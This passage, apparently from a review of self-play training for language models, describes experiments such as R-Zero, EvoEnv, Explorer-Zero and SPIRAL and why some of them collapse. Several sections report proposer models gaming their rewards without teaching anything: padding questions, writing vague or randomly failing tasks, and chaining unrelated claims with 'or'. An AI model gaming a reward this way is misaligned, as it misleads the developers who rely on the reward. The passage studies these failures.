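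The bug-setter's reward is Absolute Zero's formula on a different scale. The reward is 1 − 1.8*s* for a valid bug, where *s* is the solver's success rate, −0.8 if the solver always or never succeeds, and −1 for an invalid bug. Training lasted 150 updates on 512 graphics chips. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the 731 harder issues of SWE-Bench Pro. As a baseline, Wei and colleagues trained the same model on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests. The self-play model scored higher than the baseline throughout training, even though the final tests described the issues in ordinary language, which it had not practised on.

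This is probably the best evidence that self-made problems can replace human ones in practical work, because the two runs differed in little else. But the self-made problems still relied on code and tests that people had written, and on the history of people's changes to them. The instructions mattered too. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the model tended to change a single line, and the solver learned less.

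Rewarding the bug-setter for difficulty again made almost no difference, since a version that rewarded only valid bugs did nearly as well. Training on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play runs was clearly worse. These results agree with those from Absolute Zero and Propose, Solve, Verify. Most of the improvement comes from a fresh, varied supply of checked problems, and carefully tuning the proposer's reward adds little.

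It may be better that the proposer doesn't optimise its reward too hard. In chess, the only way to keep winning is to play well, but a proposer can earn high rewards without teaching the solver anything. Wei and colleagues give the example of a program that fails at random, in a codebase too scrambled for anyone to find the cause. The proposer could set the failure rate to whatever earned the most reward. It could also keep to one kind of problem, such as multiplying ever longer numbers, and adjust the length as the solver improved, so that the solver always had something to practise but learned little else. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing problems on varied real projects and not letting the proposer drift far from its original instructions. This restraint is odd for a self-play method, since AlphaZero benefited from exploiting its rules as fully as it could.

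### Models that build their own environments

A problem is of little further use for training once the solver has mastered it. *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoEnv, a system in which models write programs that generate any number of problems, along with code to grade the answers.

The approach relies on some tasks being easier to program than to do. A language model can write a correct sorting program in a few lines and still make mistakes when it sorts a long list without running code. Other tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, a program can add up a few numbers from a list and have the solver find numbers in the list with that total. This guarantees that an answer exists, and a proposed answer can be checked by adding up its numbers.

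The model starts with ten human-written environments and proposes new ones. Automatic checks test that each new environment runs, gives the same problem when it should, produces varied problems, accepts its own reference answer and rejects damaged answers. The model then reviews the code three times, and a single objection excludes the environment. This review relies on the model's own judgement, but the proposer gets no reward for passing it and so has no incentive to write environments that merely look right. Finally, the environment must differ from existing ones, and the solver must solve some but not all of eight trial problems.

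Shi and colleagues trained three models for 100 updates each and tested them on eight sets of mathematics, science and programming questions. Average scores rose from 49.2 to 53.1 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 72.4 to 74.8 for a stronger model of the same size, and from 71.0 to 73.2 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The baselines lowered the stronger 4-billion model's average, to 64.8 with RL on 17,000 human-made maths problems and to 69.2 with RL in a fixed set of hand-built environments. Losses this large suggest that the settings suited the baselines badly, so the gap between the methods may be exaggerated. The gains of 2 to 4 points over the starting models are more trustworthy. They are small, but these models had already had a lot of reasoning training.

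In the run with the weaker 4-billion-parameter model, the solver's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because the environments became harder. Meanwhile, its accuracy on 50 environments it had never practised in rose from 72.4 to 80.4 per cent. A falling training score can therefore be a good sign in this kind of loop. The model produced 840 accepted environments, but about two-thirds involved number theory, which limited their variety.

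In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model a much smaller part in designing its environment. People wrote a program that generates grid puzzles, in which several agents must reach their goals without colliding or falling into holes. After each round, a model with 4 billion parameters received a summary of its failures and chose new settings for the generator. For each of eight grid sizes, it set the share of puzzles, the density of holes and how often an agent would have to wait for another.

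Training took three rounds of 4,000 two-agent puzzles each. On three-agent puzzles, the share of valid solutions was 14.8 per cent before training, 40.4 per cent after RL with one randomly chosen group of settings, and 51.7 per cent after RL in which the model adjusted the settings. With five agents, the figures were 1.4, 15.1 and 18.7 per cent. The partly trained model was better at choosing settings than the original model, whose choices led to only 45.2 per cent on three-agent puzzles. The partly trained model reduced the number of puzzles on the largest grid, which were too hard to learn from, and concentrated on sizes it could nearly solve.

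These gains were fragile. When Chen and colleagues added a full description of the RL method to the model's instructions, the score on three-agent puzzles fell to 38.8 per cent, slightly below the score with random settings. They had also picked the best of six versions of the instructions partly by its results on the benchmarks they report, which tends to inflate the chosen version's score. Random settings are also a weak baseline, since an experienced engineer might have chosen better ones.

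### Longer tasks

Most of these problems have a single answer that is graded once. Office work and household chores take many steps, and it is hard to invent such tasks without knowing what the environment allows. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) let the proposer learn this by trying things in the environment.

The proposer first explores a simulated environment, then announces a task and carries it out. In a simulated house, for example, it might find a mug, wash it and put it in a cupboard. The system saves the state of the house at the end and after each subtask the proposer has marked. The solver starts from the original state and sees only the description of the task. It gets a reward of 1 if its final state matches the saved final state. Otherwise its reward is the share of subtasks it completed, so it gets partial credit if it washes the mug but leaves it on the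 table. The proposer's basic reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and the proposer gets extra reward for marking distinct subtasks and using different kinds of action.

Partial credit matters because of the way RL compares attempts. If the solver succeeds with probability *p* and makes *G* attempts, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*.

If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that all eight attempts earn the same reward is 85 per cent, so the model learns nothing from most of its practice. Now suppose that completed subtasks earn partial reward, and that all eight attempts fail but each is equally likely to have completed zero, one or two subtasks. The chance that all eight earn the same reward is then less than 0.1 per cent.

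Liu and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld (a text-based house), ScienceWorld (a text-based science laboratory) and AppWorld (a set of simulated phone apps). They compared it with two other self-play methods. R-Zero treats the most common result of the solver's attempts as correct, and Self-Challenging Agents uses a fixed proposer that writes its own checking code. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

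| Training | ALFWorld, 4 billion parameters | ScienceWorld, 4 billion parameters | AppWorld, 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| RL on human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

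Training on human-written tasks alone still worked better than self-play alone, but not by much in AppWorld. Combining them worked better than either. The combination also involved more training, with 200 updates of self-play followed by 150 on human-written tasks, so some of the advantage may come from the extra practice. Even so, self-play looks useful for preparing a model before it trains on human-written tasks, which are more expensive.

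Another comparison shows that the loop needed saved states from tasks that had actually been completed, even if only by the model itself. In a simpler version, the proposer wrote tasks without exploring, and the system treated the solver's most common final state as the correct one. The model then scored 4.8 per cent in ScienceWorld, below its starting score. Having the proposer carry out its own tasks raised the score to 24.7 per cent, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9 per cent.

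The method also needs an environment that it can reset at will and inspect completely, such as a simulated phone. On a real phone, the proposer's practice emails would go to real people, and it would be impossible to tell from a saved state whether the emails were polite.

### How far checked tasks can take the argument

Apart from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof, the RL runs here lasted a few hundred updates at most, compared with 700,000 for AlphaZero. The comparison is loose because the amount of work in an update differs greatly between them, but the shorter runs provide little evidence about whether a language model could keep improving for as long as AlphaZero did. They show that the loop can get started and that, over a short run, it can match or beat training on human-made problems.

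The experiments use a checker in both practice and the final test, so the gains are easy to trust. Together they are good evidence that self-generated training works on tasks whose answers are easy to check. But even the most surprising transfers are between tasks with definite answers, such as from Python puzzles to competition mathematics. A model could make all of these gains without getting better at advising a client or explaining an idea, and tests like these would not detect the lack of improvement. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which practised only reasoning tasks, had limited ability in broader areas, such as writing and general question answering.

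## Experiments where the loop stalls or collapses

R-Zero, a self-play system for language models, has no checker. It improves for a few rounds and then gets worse, and several later papers try to explain why.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started a proposer and a solver from the same base model and trained them in turn. The proposer writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. If *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

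1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. It therefore does best when half the answers agree. After five updates the proposer writes 8,000 new questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver then trains on these for 15 updates with a self-consistency reward, which is 1 for every answer that matches the majority.

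This worked well at first. With a 4-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, the average score on seven sets of maths problems rose from 42.6 to 49.9 per cent in three rounds. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning it rose from 26.3 to 31.2 per cent, although the model had practised only maths. Training the proposer mattered more than it had in Absolute Zero. When an untrained proposer wrote the questions, the maths score reached only 45.0 per cent.

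The score fell sharply in the fourth round. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round, and larger models generally lasted longer before declining. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds with the 4-billion-parameter model. In their tests, its score started at 46.2 per cent, peaked at 49.1 in round three and ended at 34.6.

### How R-Zero goes wrong

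One cause is that the solver agrees with itself on wrong answers, as in the earlier majority-vote example. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to check samples of R-Zero's training answers. The share that were correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. Li and colleagues found that by round ten, the solver's majority answer was right on only 2 per cent of the questions that had a proper answer.

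Wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, though. In another check by R-Zero's developers, the smallest model began to decline when 71 per cent of its training answers were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the figure fell to 49 per cent.

Many of the questions are also faulty. In samples that Li and colleagues checked with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, the share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in round one to 39.5 per cent in round five. R-Zero's filter made this worse, since only about 28 per cent of the questions that passed it were valid. For example, a question might ask for the area of a triangle but give only two sides and not the angle between them. The solver will make different assumptions on different attempts, so its answers will partly agree, as they would on a hard but valid question.

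Li and colleagues tested how much invalid questions matter by training on two versions of the same 1,273 questions. In one version, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the 507 invalid questions while trying to keep their difficulty about the same. The model trained on the repaired set finished at 49.9 per cent in maths, compared with 46.5 per cent for the model trained on the original set.

The proposer also learns to generate the same types of question in different words. In round five, three types made up 59.5 per cent of a sample of 200 questions. R-Zero's penalty is supposed to prevent this, but it groups questions by wording, and it split the most common type into 22 groups. The penalty for each question is its group's share of the batch. If one type filled 30 per cent of a batch, each of its questions should get a penalty of 0.3, but if they were spread evenly over 22 groups, each would get less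 than 0.014.

The proposer can also earn its reward by writing longer questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* reports that the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions fell by almost half in the first 50 updates, then recovered because the questions became much longer. Longer questions contain more distinct word pairs even when the mathematics is no more varied. The added length also made the questions harder to answer, though they didn't require deeper reasoning.

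In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) suspect that the proposer drifts because ordinary language has no equivalent of a game's rules to determine whether a question is difficult for a good reason. They also found that most of the narrowing happens between the first and second rounds, well before R-Zero's scores start to fall, and that a standard measure of repeated wording barely detects it.

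### Filtering the questions

If bad questions cause much of the damage, keeping them out of training might help more than improving the grades. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Survive or Collapse* by varying the two separately. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs and then predicted what they would print.

Their filter, like Absolute Zero's, admits a program only if it finishes and prints the same thing when run twice. It doesn't use the solver's answer. The solver's reward depends either on the true output or on how many of its 16 attempts agree. The proposer's reward is higher when the solver does badly, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

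Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations and repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers, in which every accepted expression has exactly one answer. The table gives the share of new problems the model solved.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
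| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Model before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

In Python, every run that used the filter learned, and every run without it collapsed. Even a solver trained only on agreement among its own answers did nearly as well as one trained on the correct answers, provided the questions had definite answers.

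The artificial language helps to separate two causes of collapse. Without the filter, the Python proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance details, such as the order in which Python lists the members of a set. A solver can't learn from the "true" output of such a program, because the output may differ on the next run. The artificial language rules out these programs, and solvers trained on true outputs in that language stayed close to their starting level.

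The solvers that trained on agreement got worse in both settings. They learned to give the same answer on every attempt, whether or not it was right. In Python, their agreement was nearly perfect within about 200 updates, but their true accuracy was close to zero.

Without the filter, and with a solver trained on agreement, collapse in Python came sooner when the proposer's reward used the true outputs, which seems backwards. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a single answer. The solver's reward did not depend on the true outputs, so cleaner programs only helped it agree with itself faster. This explanation is plausible, but the effect may not be general. In the artificial language, the run with the truth-based proposer finished with higher accuracy than the other run (0.38 against 0.18).

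The filter also has to be fairly strict. When Pu and colleagues let through 20 per cent of the programs that should have failed, accuracy was still 0.65, but at 40 per cent it was 0.004. An average that included other kinds of coding problem was still slightly above its starting level at 40 per cent, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. The gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training questions gave a much earlier warning, rising from 0.16 to 0.44 when only 5 per cent of the bad programs got through.

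The results for smaller leaks are harder to interpret. A 5 per cent leak from the beginning left accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.67. When Pu and colleagues introduced the same leak after 150 updates, accuracy was down to 0.48 by update 500, compared with 0.69 for the run with no leak. Oddly, the later leak did more harm, which suggests that results may vary a good deal from run to run.

Even with the strict filter, the model had stalled by about update 440. It learned quickly for about 160 updates, then more slowly from stored questions. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's questions were both valid and suitably difficult.

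Filtering is also easier in this experiment than it would be in most subjects. Running a program twice is a simple and nearly complete test of whether "what does this print?" has an answer. No equally simple test exists for a maths question in English, let alone a question about business strategy.

### Guiding the proposer

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained for much longer and used the proof checker Lean to grade every proof, so wrong answers never earned a reward. The proposer could still pose poor problems, however. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, gives copies of one 7-billion-parameter model three roles.

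The solver tries to prove 3,323 theorems, which come mostly from human-written problems at levels from school to undergraduate mathematics. For each theorem still unproved, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related one, and the solver tries to prove that too. The guide, whose weights stay fixed, rates how useful and how tidy the new theorem is. The conjecturer's reward is the product

*R* = *R*_solve × *R*_guide.

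If the solver succeeds in a share *s* of its eight attempts, *R*_solve is 1 − *s*. It is zero if every attempt fails, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch. The guide's part is

*R*_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

where relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to zero. Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide rates it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The reward is then 0.75 × 6, or 4.5, before the system rescales the rewards in each batch. If the guide had rated the complexity at 3, the conjecturer would have earned nothing.

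Bailey and colleagues ran this for about 200 rounds and compared it with the best of three plain RL methods on the same theorems. They fitted a curve to the share of theorems that each method had proved at least once, and used it to estimate where progress would level off. Self-play's estimated limit was 7 per cent higher than plain RL's, and self-play passed plain RL's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds. It also proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems that plain RL never proved, although by then it had made twice as many attempts.

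After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters could prove in four attempts each (its pass@4). This comparison favors self-play because the small model had up to 1,600 attempts at each theorem over 200 rounds and trained on its successes. The result shows how much long practice on a particular set of problems can achieve, but not that the small model was better at mathematics in general.

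When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the conjecturer learned to write long theorems that joined several unrelated claims with "or". More than 80 per cent of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with under 10 per cent of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove many of them but learned little from doing so.

However, the estimated limit without the guide was still 65.5 per cent, compared with 67.1 per cent with it. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point benefit is real but small. When they also stopped showing the conjecturer the unproved theorems, self-play was no better than plain RL. Most of self-play's advantage therefore seems to come from aiming practice at a fixed list of theorems that people supplied.

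The guide also took a good deal of human work. Bailey and colleagues made a long trial run, read the theorems it produced and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the faults they found. They expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what counts as a useful stepping stone will change as the solver improves.

The solver can also stall the loop. With one common RL method, its attempts at each theorem became almost identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward for theorems of either kind, so it stopped learning.

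### Other remedies for R-Zero

R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, adds a small amount of human data to R-Zero. The proposer sees up to five human-written examples before it writes a question, and the solver trains on human questions alongside the new ones. With about 11,600 human examples, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 per cent on nine tests, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. A model trained on the full collection of 232,000 examples scored 56.0. A 4-billion-parameter model did better with the full collection, scoring 54.3 compared with 50.7 for R-Few.

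Dineen and colleagues use vocabulary dropout, which needs no human examples. They block a random 15 or 25 per cent of the proposer's vocabulary and change the selection for every batch, so that the proposer can't keep using the same template. After five rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model with 25 per cent blocked averaged 43.8 per cent in maths, compared with 39.4 for ordinary R-Zero. A 4-billion-parameter model gained a point with 15 per cent blocked but scored lower with 25 per cent. The method makes questions more varied, but in every version, with or without dropout, only about a third of the proposer's answers were correct by the last round.

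*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) instead rewards questions on neglected topics. The system sorts questions into 128 areas of mathematics, based on about 12,500 existing problems, and keeps a record across rounds of which areas the proposer has covered. It scored about 4 points higher than R-Zero on two sets of maths problems.

The longest-lasting improvement on R-Zero comes from Li and colleagues. They used GPT-5.6-Sol to label a set of R-Zero's questions as valid or invalid, and trained the solver to reject the invalid ones. During self-play, the solver judges each new question nine times, and the proposer loses reward if most judgements are negative. A fixed copy of the base model also compares the question with eight others from the same batch and rejects it if any of them is essentially the same exercise. A question has about a 43 per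 cent chance of passing this comparison if 10 per cent of the batch is of the same type, and about a 6 per cent chance if 30 per cent is.

With these changes the maths score was highest in round ten, at 51.9 per cent, when R-Zero's had fallen to 34.6. At least 94 per cent of the proposer's questions were valid from round four onwards. Without the validity judgements, performance collapsed late in training, while removing only the novelty check caused a milder decline. Making the novelty check stricter by doubling the number of comparisons also lowered the score, evidently because some harder versions of a familiar exercise are worth practising.

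### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers also disagree about whether RL with a checker teaches a model anything new or only improves abilities it already has. If it only improves existing abilities, a self-generated loop of this kind could never take a model far beyond what it learned in pre-training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) provides the best-known evidence for this view. It compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The trained models also reasoned in ways that the base models sometimes already did. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning.

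An example shows how both halves of this result can be true. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Average accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 16 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

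Later work shows that such losses can hide real gains. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that a standard RL method lost 6.3 per cent of the problems that the base model could solve but newly solved 5.4 per cent. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model would therefore have solved some of these problems in another 256 attempts without any training. The paper's stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight trial attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

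*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that a single reward currently has to preserve rare solutions, make reliable ones more reliable and discover new ones. In tests on one family of models and two sets of maths problems, the paper's training method did better mostly by preserving what the base model could already do.

The newest evidence is mixed too. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through RL on school maths problems. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They found no improvement in how clearly the model's internal activity distinguished sound reasoning from mistakes, and conclude that RL leaves the model's thinking unchanged. The model could already solve nearly all the problems before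 RL, which fits their conclusion but also left the test little room to reveal new ability. The share solved within 256 attempts still rose, whereas the 2025 result suggests it should have fallen.

Self-Guided Self-Play is better evidence that a loop can add ability. The system proved more theorems than either plain RL or repeated sampling from the original model, and Lean checks every proof, so lucky guesses don't count. AlphaZero started with random weights, so it had no hidden skill for training to bring out. RL can therefore create ability, but the short runs typical of language models seem mostly to make existing ability more reliable.

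Reliability matters a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step task about 11 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it will succeed about 82 per cent of the time. Making better use of abilities it already has could therefore let a model finish tasks it almost always failed before.

### Are the failures fundamental?

Collapse looks fixable, because researchers have traced it to particular faults, and correcting those faults has kept systems stable for ten rounds in one case and about 200 in another. A developer can also stop the loop before the decline begins. When Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model first with R-Zero and then on human-labelled problems, it scored 2.35 points higher than when trained on those problems alone.

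The argument for a deeper limit is that most of the remedies bring in something from outside the loop, such as a proof checker, human examples or a stronger model's labels. Vocabulary dropout is an exception, but it doesn't correct wrong answers. With only its own grading to learn from, a model cannot correct a mistake it makes consistently.

Plateaus have proved harder to fix than collapse. Li and colleagues' method reached 51.6 per cent within five rounds, and the next five added only 0.3 points. Bailey and colleagues' curve levels off with about a third of the theorems unproved, however long training continues. Both figures come from small models. R-Zero's larger models kept improving for longer than its smaller ones, so the plateau may be higher for the much larger models that leading developers train.

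## Evidence beyond tasks with a checker

A model that teaches itself to pass programming tests may still give poor legal advice. It might get better at such work if the skills it learns on checkable tasks carry over, or if it learns to grade work that no checker can. Researchers have tested both possibilities much less than self-play with a checker.

### From simple games to exam questions

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three small games and then tested them on exam questions. The games were noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards) and a simple negotiation game. The same model played both sides. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then its move, and it received a reward only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training lasted 400 updates and included no exam questions.

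Six of the eight tests were in mathematics. The other two covered graduate-level science and a wide range of academic subjects. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Before training | After copying expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
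| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The models in the middle column learned to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model, and they gained less than the models trained through self-play. Training against fixed opponents also worked less well. Training against random moves led to collapse. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the trained model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, but its exam scores levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit. In self-play, the model won only 51 or 52 per cent of its games against a slightly older version of itself, so the games stayed difficult.

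Self-play needed one adjustment to be stable. The first player has an advantage in noughts and crosses, so a win means less for that player than for the second. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of results for each role in each game and subtracted it from the reward. If the first player averages 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for that player and 1.3 for the second. Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on the reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

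To see what carried over, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model reasoned case by case in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the maths solutions, which makes sense because few maths problems call for it. These habits became more common as the maths scores rose, which is consistent with transfer but doesn't prove that the habits caused the improvement.

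Much of the gain may come from the base models having had little practice at answering questions, so that almost any training that rewards careful reasoning might help them. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that had already had further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Training on three-card poker alone took the 4-billion-parameter model to 43.4 per cent, nearly as high as training on all three games, and such a small game seems unlikely to involve most of the skills a maths exam tests. The game results are also consistent with this explanation. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7 per cent and the self-play model 59.5 per cent, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6 per cent.

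*MARSHAL* reports a similar but smaller effect. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model by self-play on cooperative and competitive games, then used it in systems where several AI agents work on a problem together. Scores on reasoning tests rose by 3.5 per cent on average. Two groups have now found that practice at games helps with exams, but exam questions also have definite answers. Neither result covers tasks that need judgement about people or about what a client wants.

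### Training from random weights

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses no human text. It trains two networks that both start from random weights. A generator writes short computer programs, and a learner predicts each program's output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time. Other language-model loops start from a pre-trained model because one with random weights would almost never earn a reward. This learner gets useful feedback from the beginning because it is shown the correct byte after each prediction.

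The programs use a language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations. It can express any computation, given enough time and memory. Every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make syntax errors. For example, the program `+[.++]` adds 1 to a number that starts at zero, then repeatedly prints the number and adds 2, giving 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

Choosing the generator's reward was the hard part. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can make its output less predictable without limit by mixing in random bytes, which contain nothing to learn. R-Zero's proposer had a similar problem with questions that were hard only because they left out necessary information.

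They chose a reward for learning progress instead. Let *g*ᵢ be how quickly the learner's error on a sequence changes as weight *i* changes, and *d*ᵢ how far that weight has moved since the halfway point of training so far. Let *p*ᵢ be a scaling factor from the training algorithm. The reward is

*r* = |Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*p*ᵢ*d*ᵢ|.

It is large when a sequence would push the weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Suppose the learner has only two weights, both with a scaling factor of 1, and that the first has recently moved by 0.4 while the second hasn't moved. A half-learned pattern with *g* = (0.5, 0.1) earns 0.2. Random noise might give *g* = (0.05, 0.9), a strong push in an unrelated direction, and earn only 0.02. A pattern the learner has mastered gives a *g* near zero and earns almost nothing.

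The learner then had to predict data that had played no part in updating its weights, including web text, photographs, speech, melodies, computer code and human DNA, all converted to bytes. Its error fell smoothly as the computation used for self-play grew, following

*L* = *E* + *AC*⁻ᵇ,

where *L* is the error, *C* is the computation and *E* is a floor that more computation does not lower. The exponent *b* determines how quickly the error approaches the floor. The table compares it with published values for models trained directly on the same kind of data. The last column shows how much of the error above the floor disappears when self-play uses ten times as much computation.

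| Data | Exponent with self-play | Published exponents | Reduction from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 | 25% |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 | 28% |
| Speech (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 | 45% |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 | 26% |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 | 23% |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 | 63% |

A learner with a high exponent can still predict poorly, because the floor can be high too. In one set of tests, a learner with a million parameters needed 5.34 bits to specify each byte of web text. Guessing needs 8 bits, and a good language model trained on text needs less than 1. The DNA result may also be less impressive than it looks. The DNA files use only eight of the 256 possible byte values, and learning this alone reduces the bits needed per byte from 8 to 3.

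Cowsik and colleagues explain the smooth improvement by dividing what there is to learn into two kinds. Contingent information is specific to one world or dataset, such as the spelling of a word. Universal structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, appears in many kinds of data. They write the error as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*_c^β + *C*/*D*_u^γ,

where *N* is the size of the model, *D*_c the amount of contingent information available, *D*_u the amount of universal structure, and *C* is now just a constant. Self-play can increase *D*_u but not *D*_c, so the third term stays fixed and raises the floor. This agrees with the theory that no loop can learn a fact that never enters it. The formula is a proposal, though, and it yields a power law only on the further assumption that self-play produces universal structure at a power-law rate.

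The learner improved much more slowly when the adapting generator was replaced with fixed data, in the form of programs drawn at random from the same language. A second kind of fixed data, from random grammars designed by hand to produce nested structure, worked better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. The self-play learner could also pick up new tasks from examples, without changing its weights. It became almost perfect at reversing strings and looking up entries in a list. When shown sums of two numbers, it began to get the lower half of the binary digits correct after about four examples and the upper half after about eight. No learner trained on either kind of fixed data could do all of these tasks.

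The generator itself improved. By round 512 it had written programs that print Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which appeared among 164 million random programs. New learners also did better on natural data when they were trained on programs from later in the generator's development.

The learning-progress reward may explain less of the gain over random programs than its design suggests. Cowsik and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the programs in each batch, so that a program's reward no longer depended on what the learner learned from it. On web text, the million-parameter learner then needed 5.96 bits per byte, compared with 5.34 under the proper reward and 7.75 with random programs, so about three-quarters of the gain remained. On images only about a third remained, so the reward mattered more there.

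Models trained first by self-play also needed less natural data. A model with 24 million parameters needed 421 million tokens of image data to finish learning after self-play, compared with 588 million when it started from random weights. For audio, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. The final difference in quality was small, and these figures exclude the self-play training itself.

All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results don't show that the trend would continue at the size of a commercial model. The experiment also used some natural data. Cowsik and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate by checking the error on web text and DNA, which makes the results on images and sound somewhat cleaner evidence. They also picked the reward after trying several at small scale.

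Even so, this is the most general result from any self-generated loop so far. Skill at predicting the output of tiny programs carried over to photographs and speech, which have almost nothing in common with that output on the surface. This makes it more plausible that a model could learn broadly useful patterns from such a loop. A model trained this way would still lack facts about the world, such as that Paris is in France, and predicting the next byte of a sentence about a contract is a very different task from advising someone whether to sign it.

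### Models as graders

The other route is to replace the checker with a model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. It then judges which of two answers is less harmful, and these judgements are used to train the model that provides the reward. People wrote the principles and still judged helpfulness.

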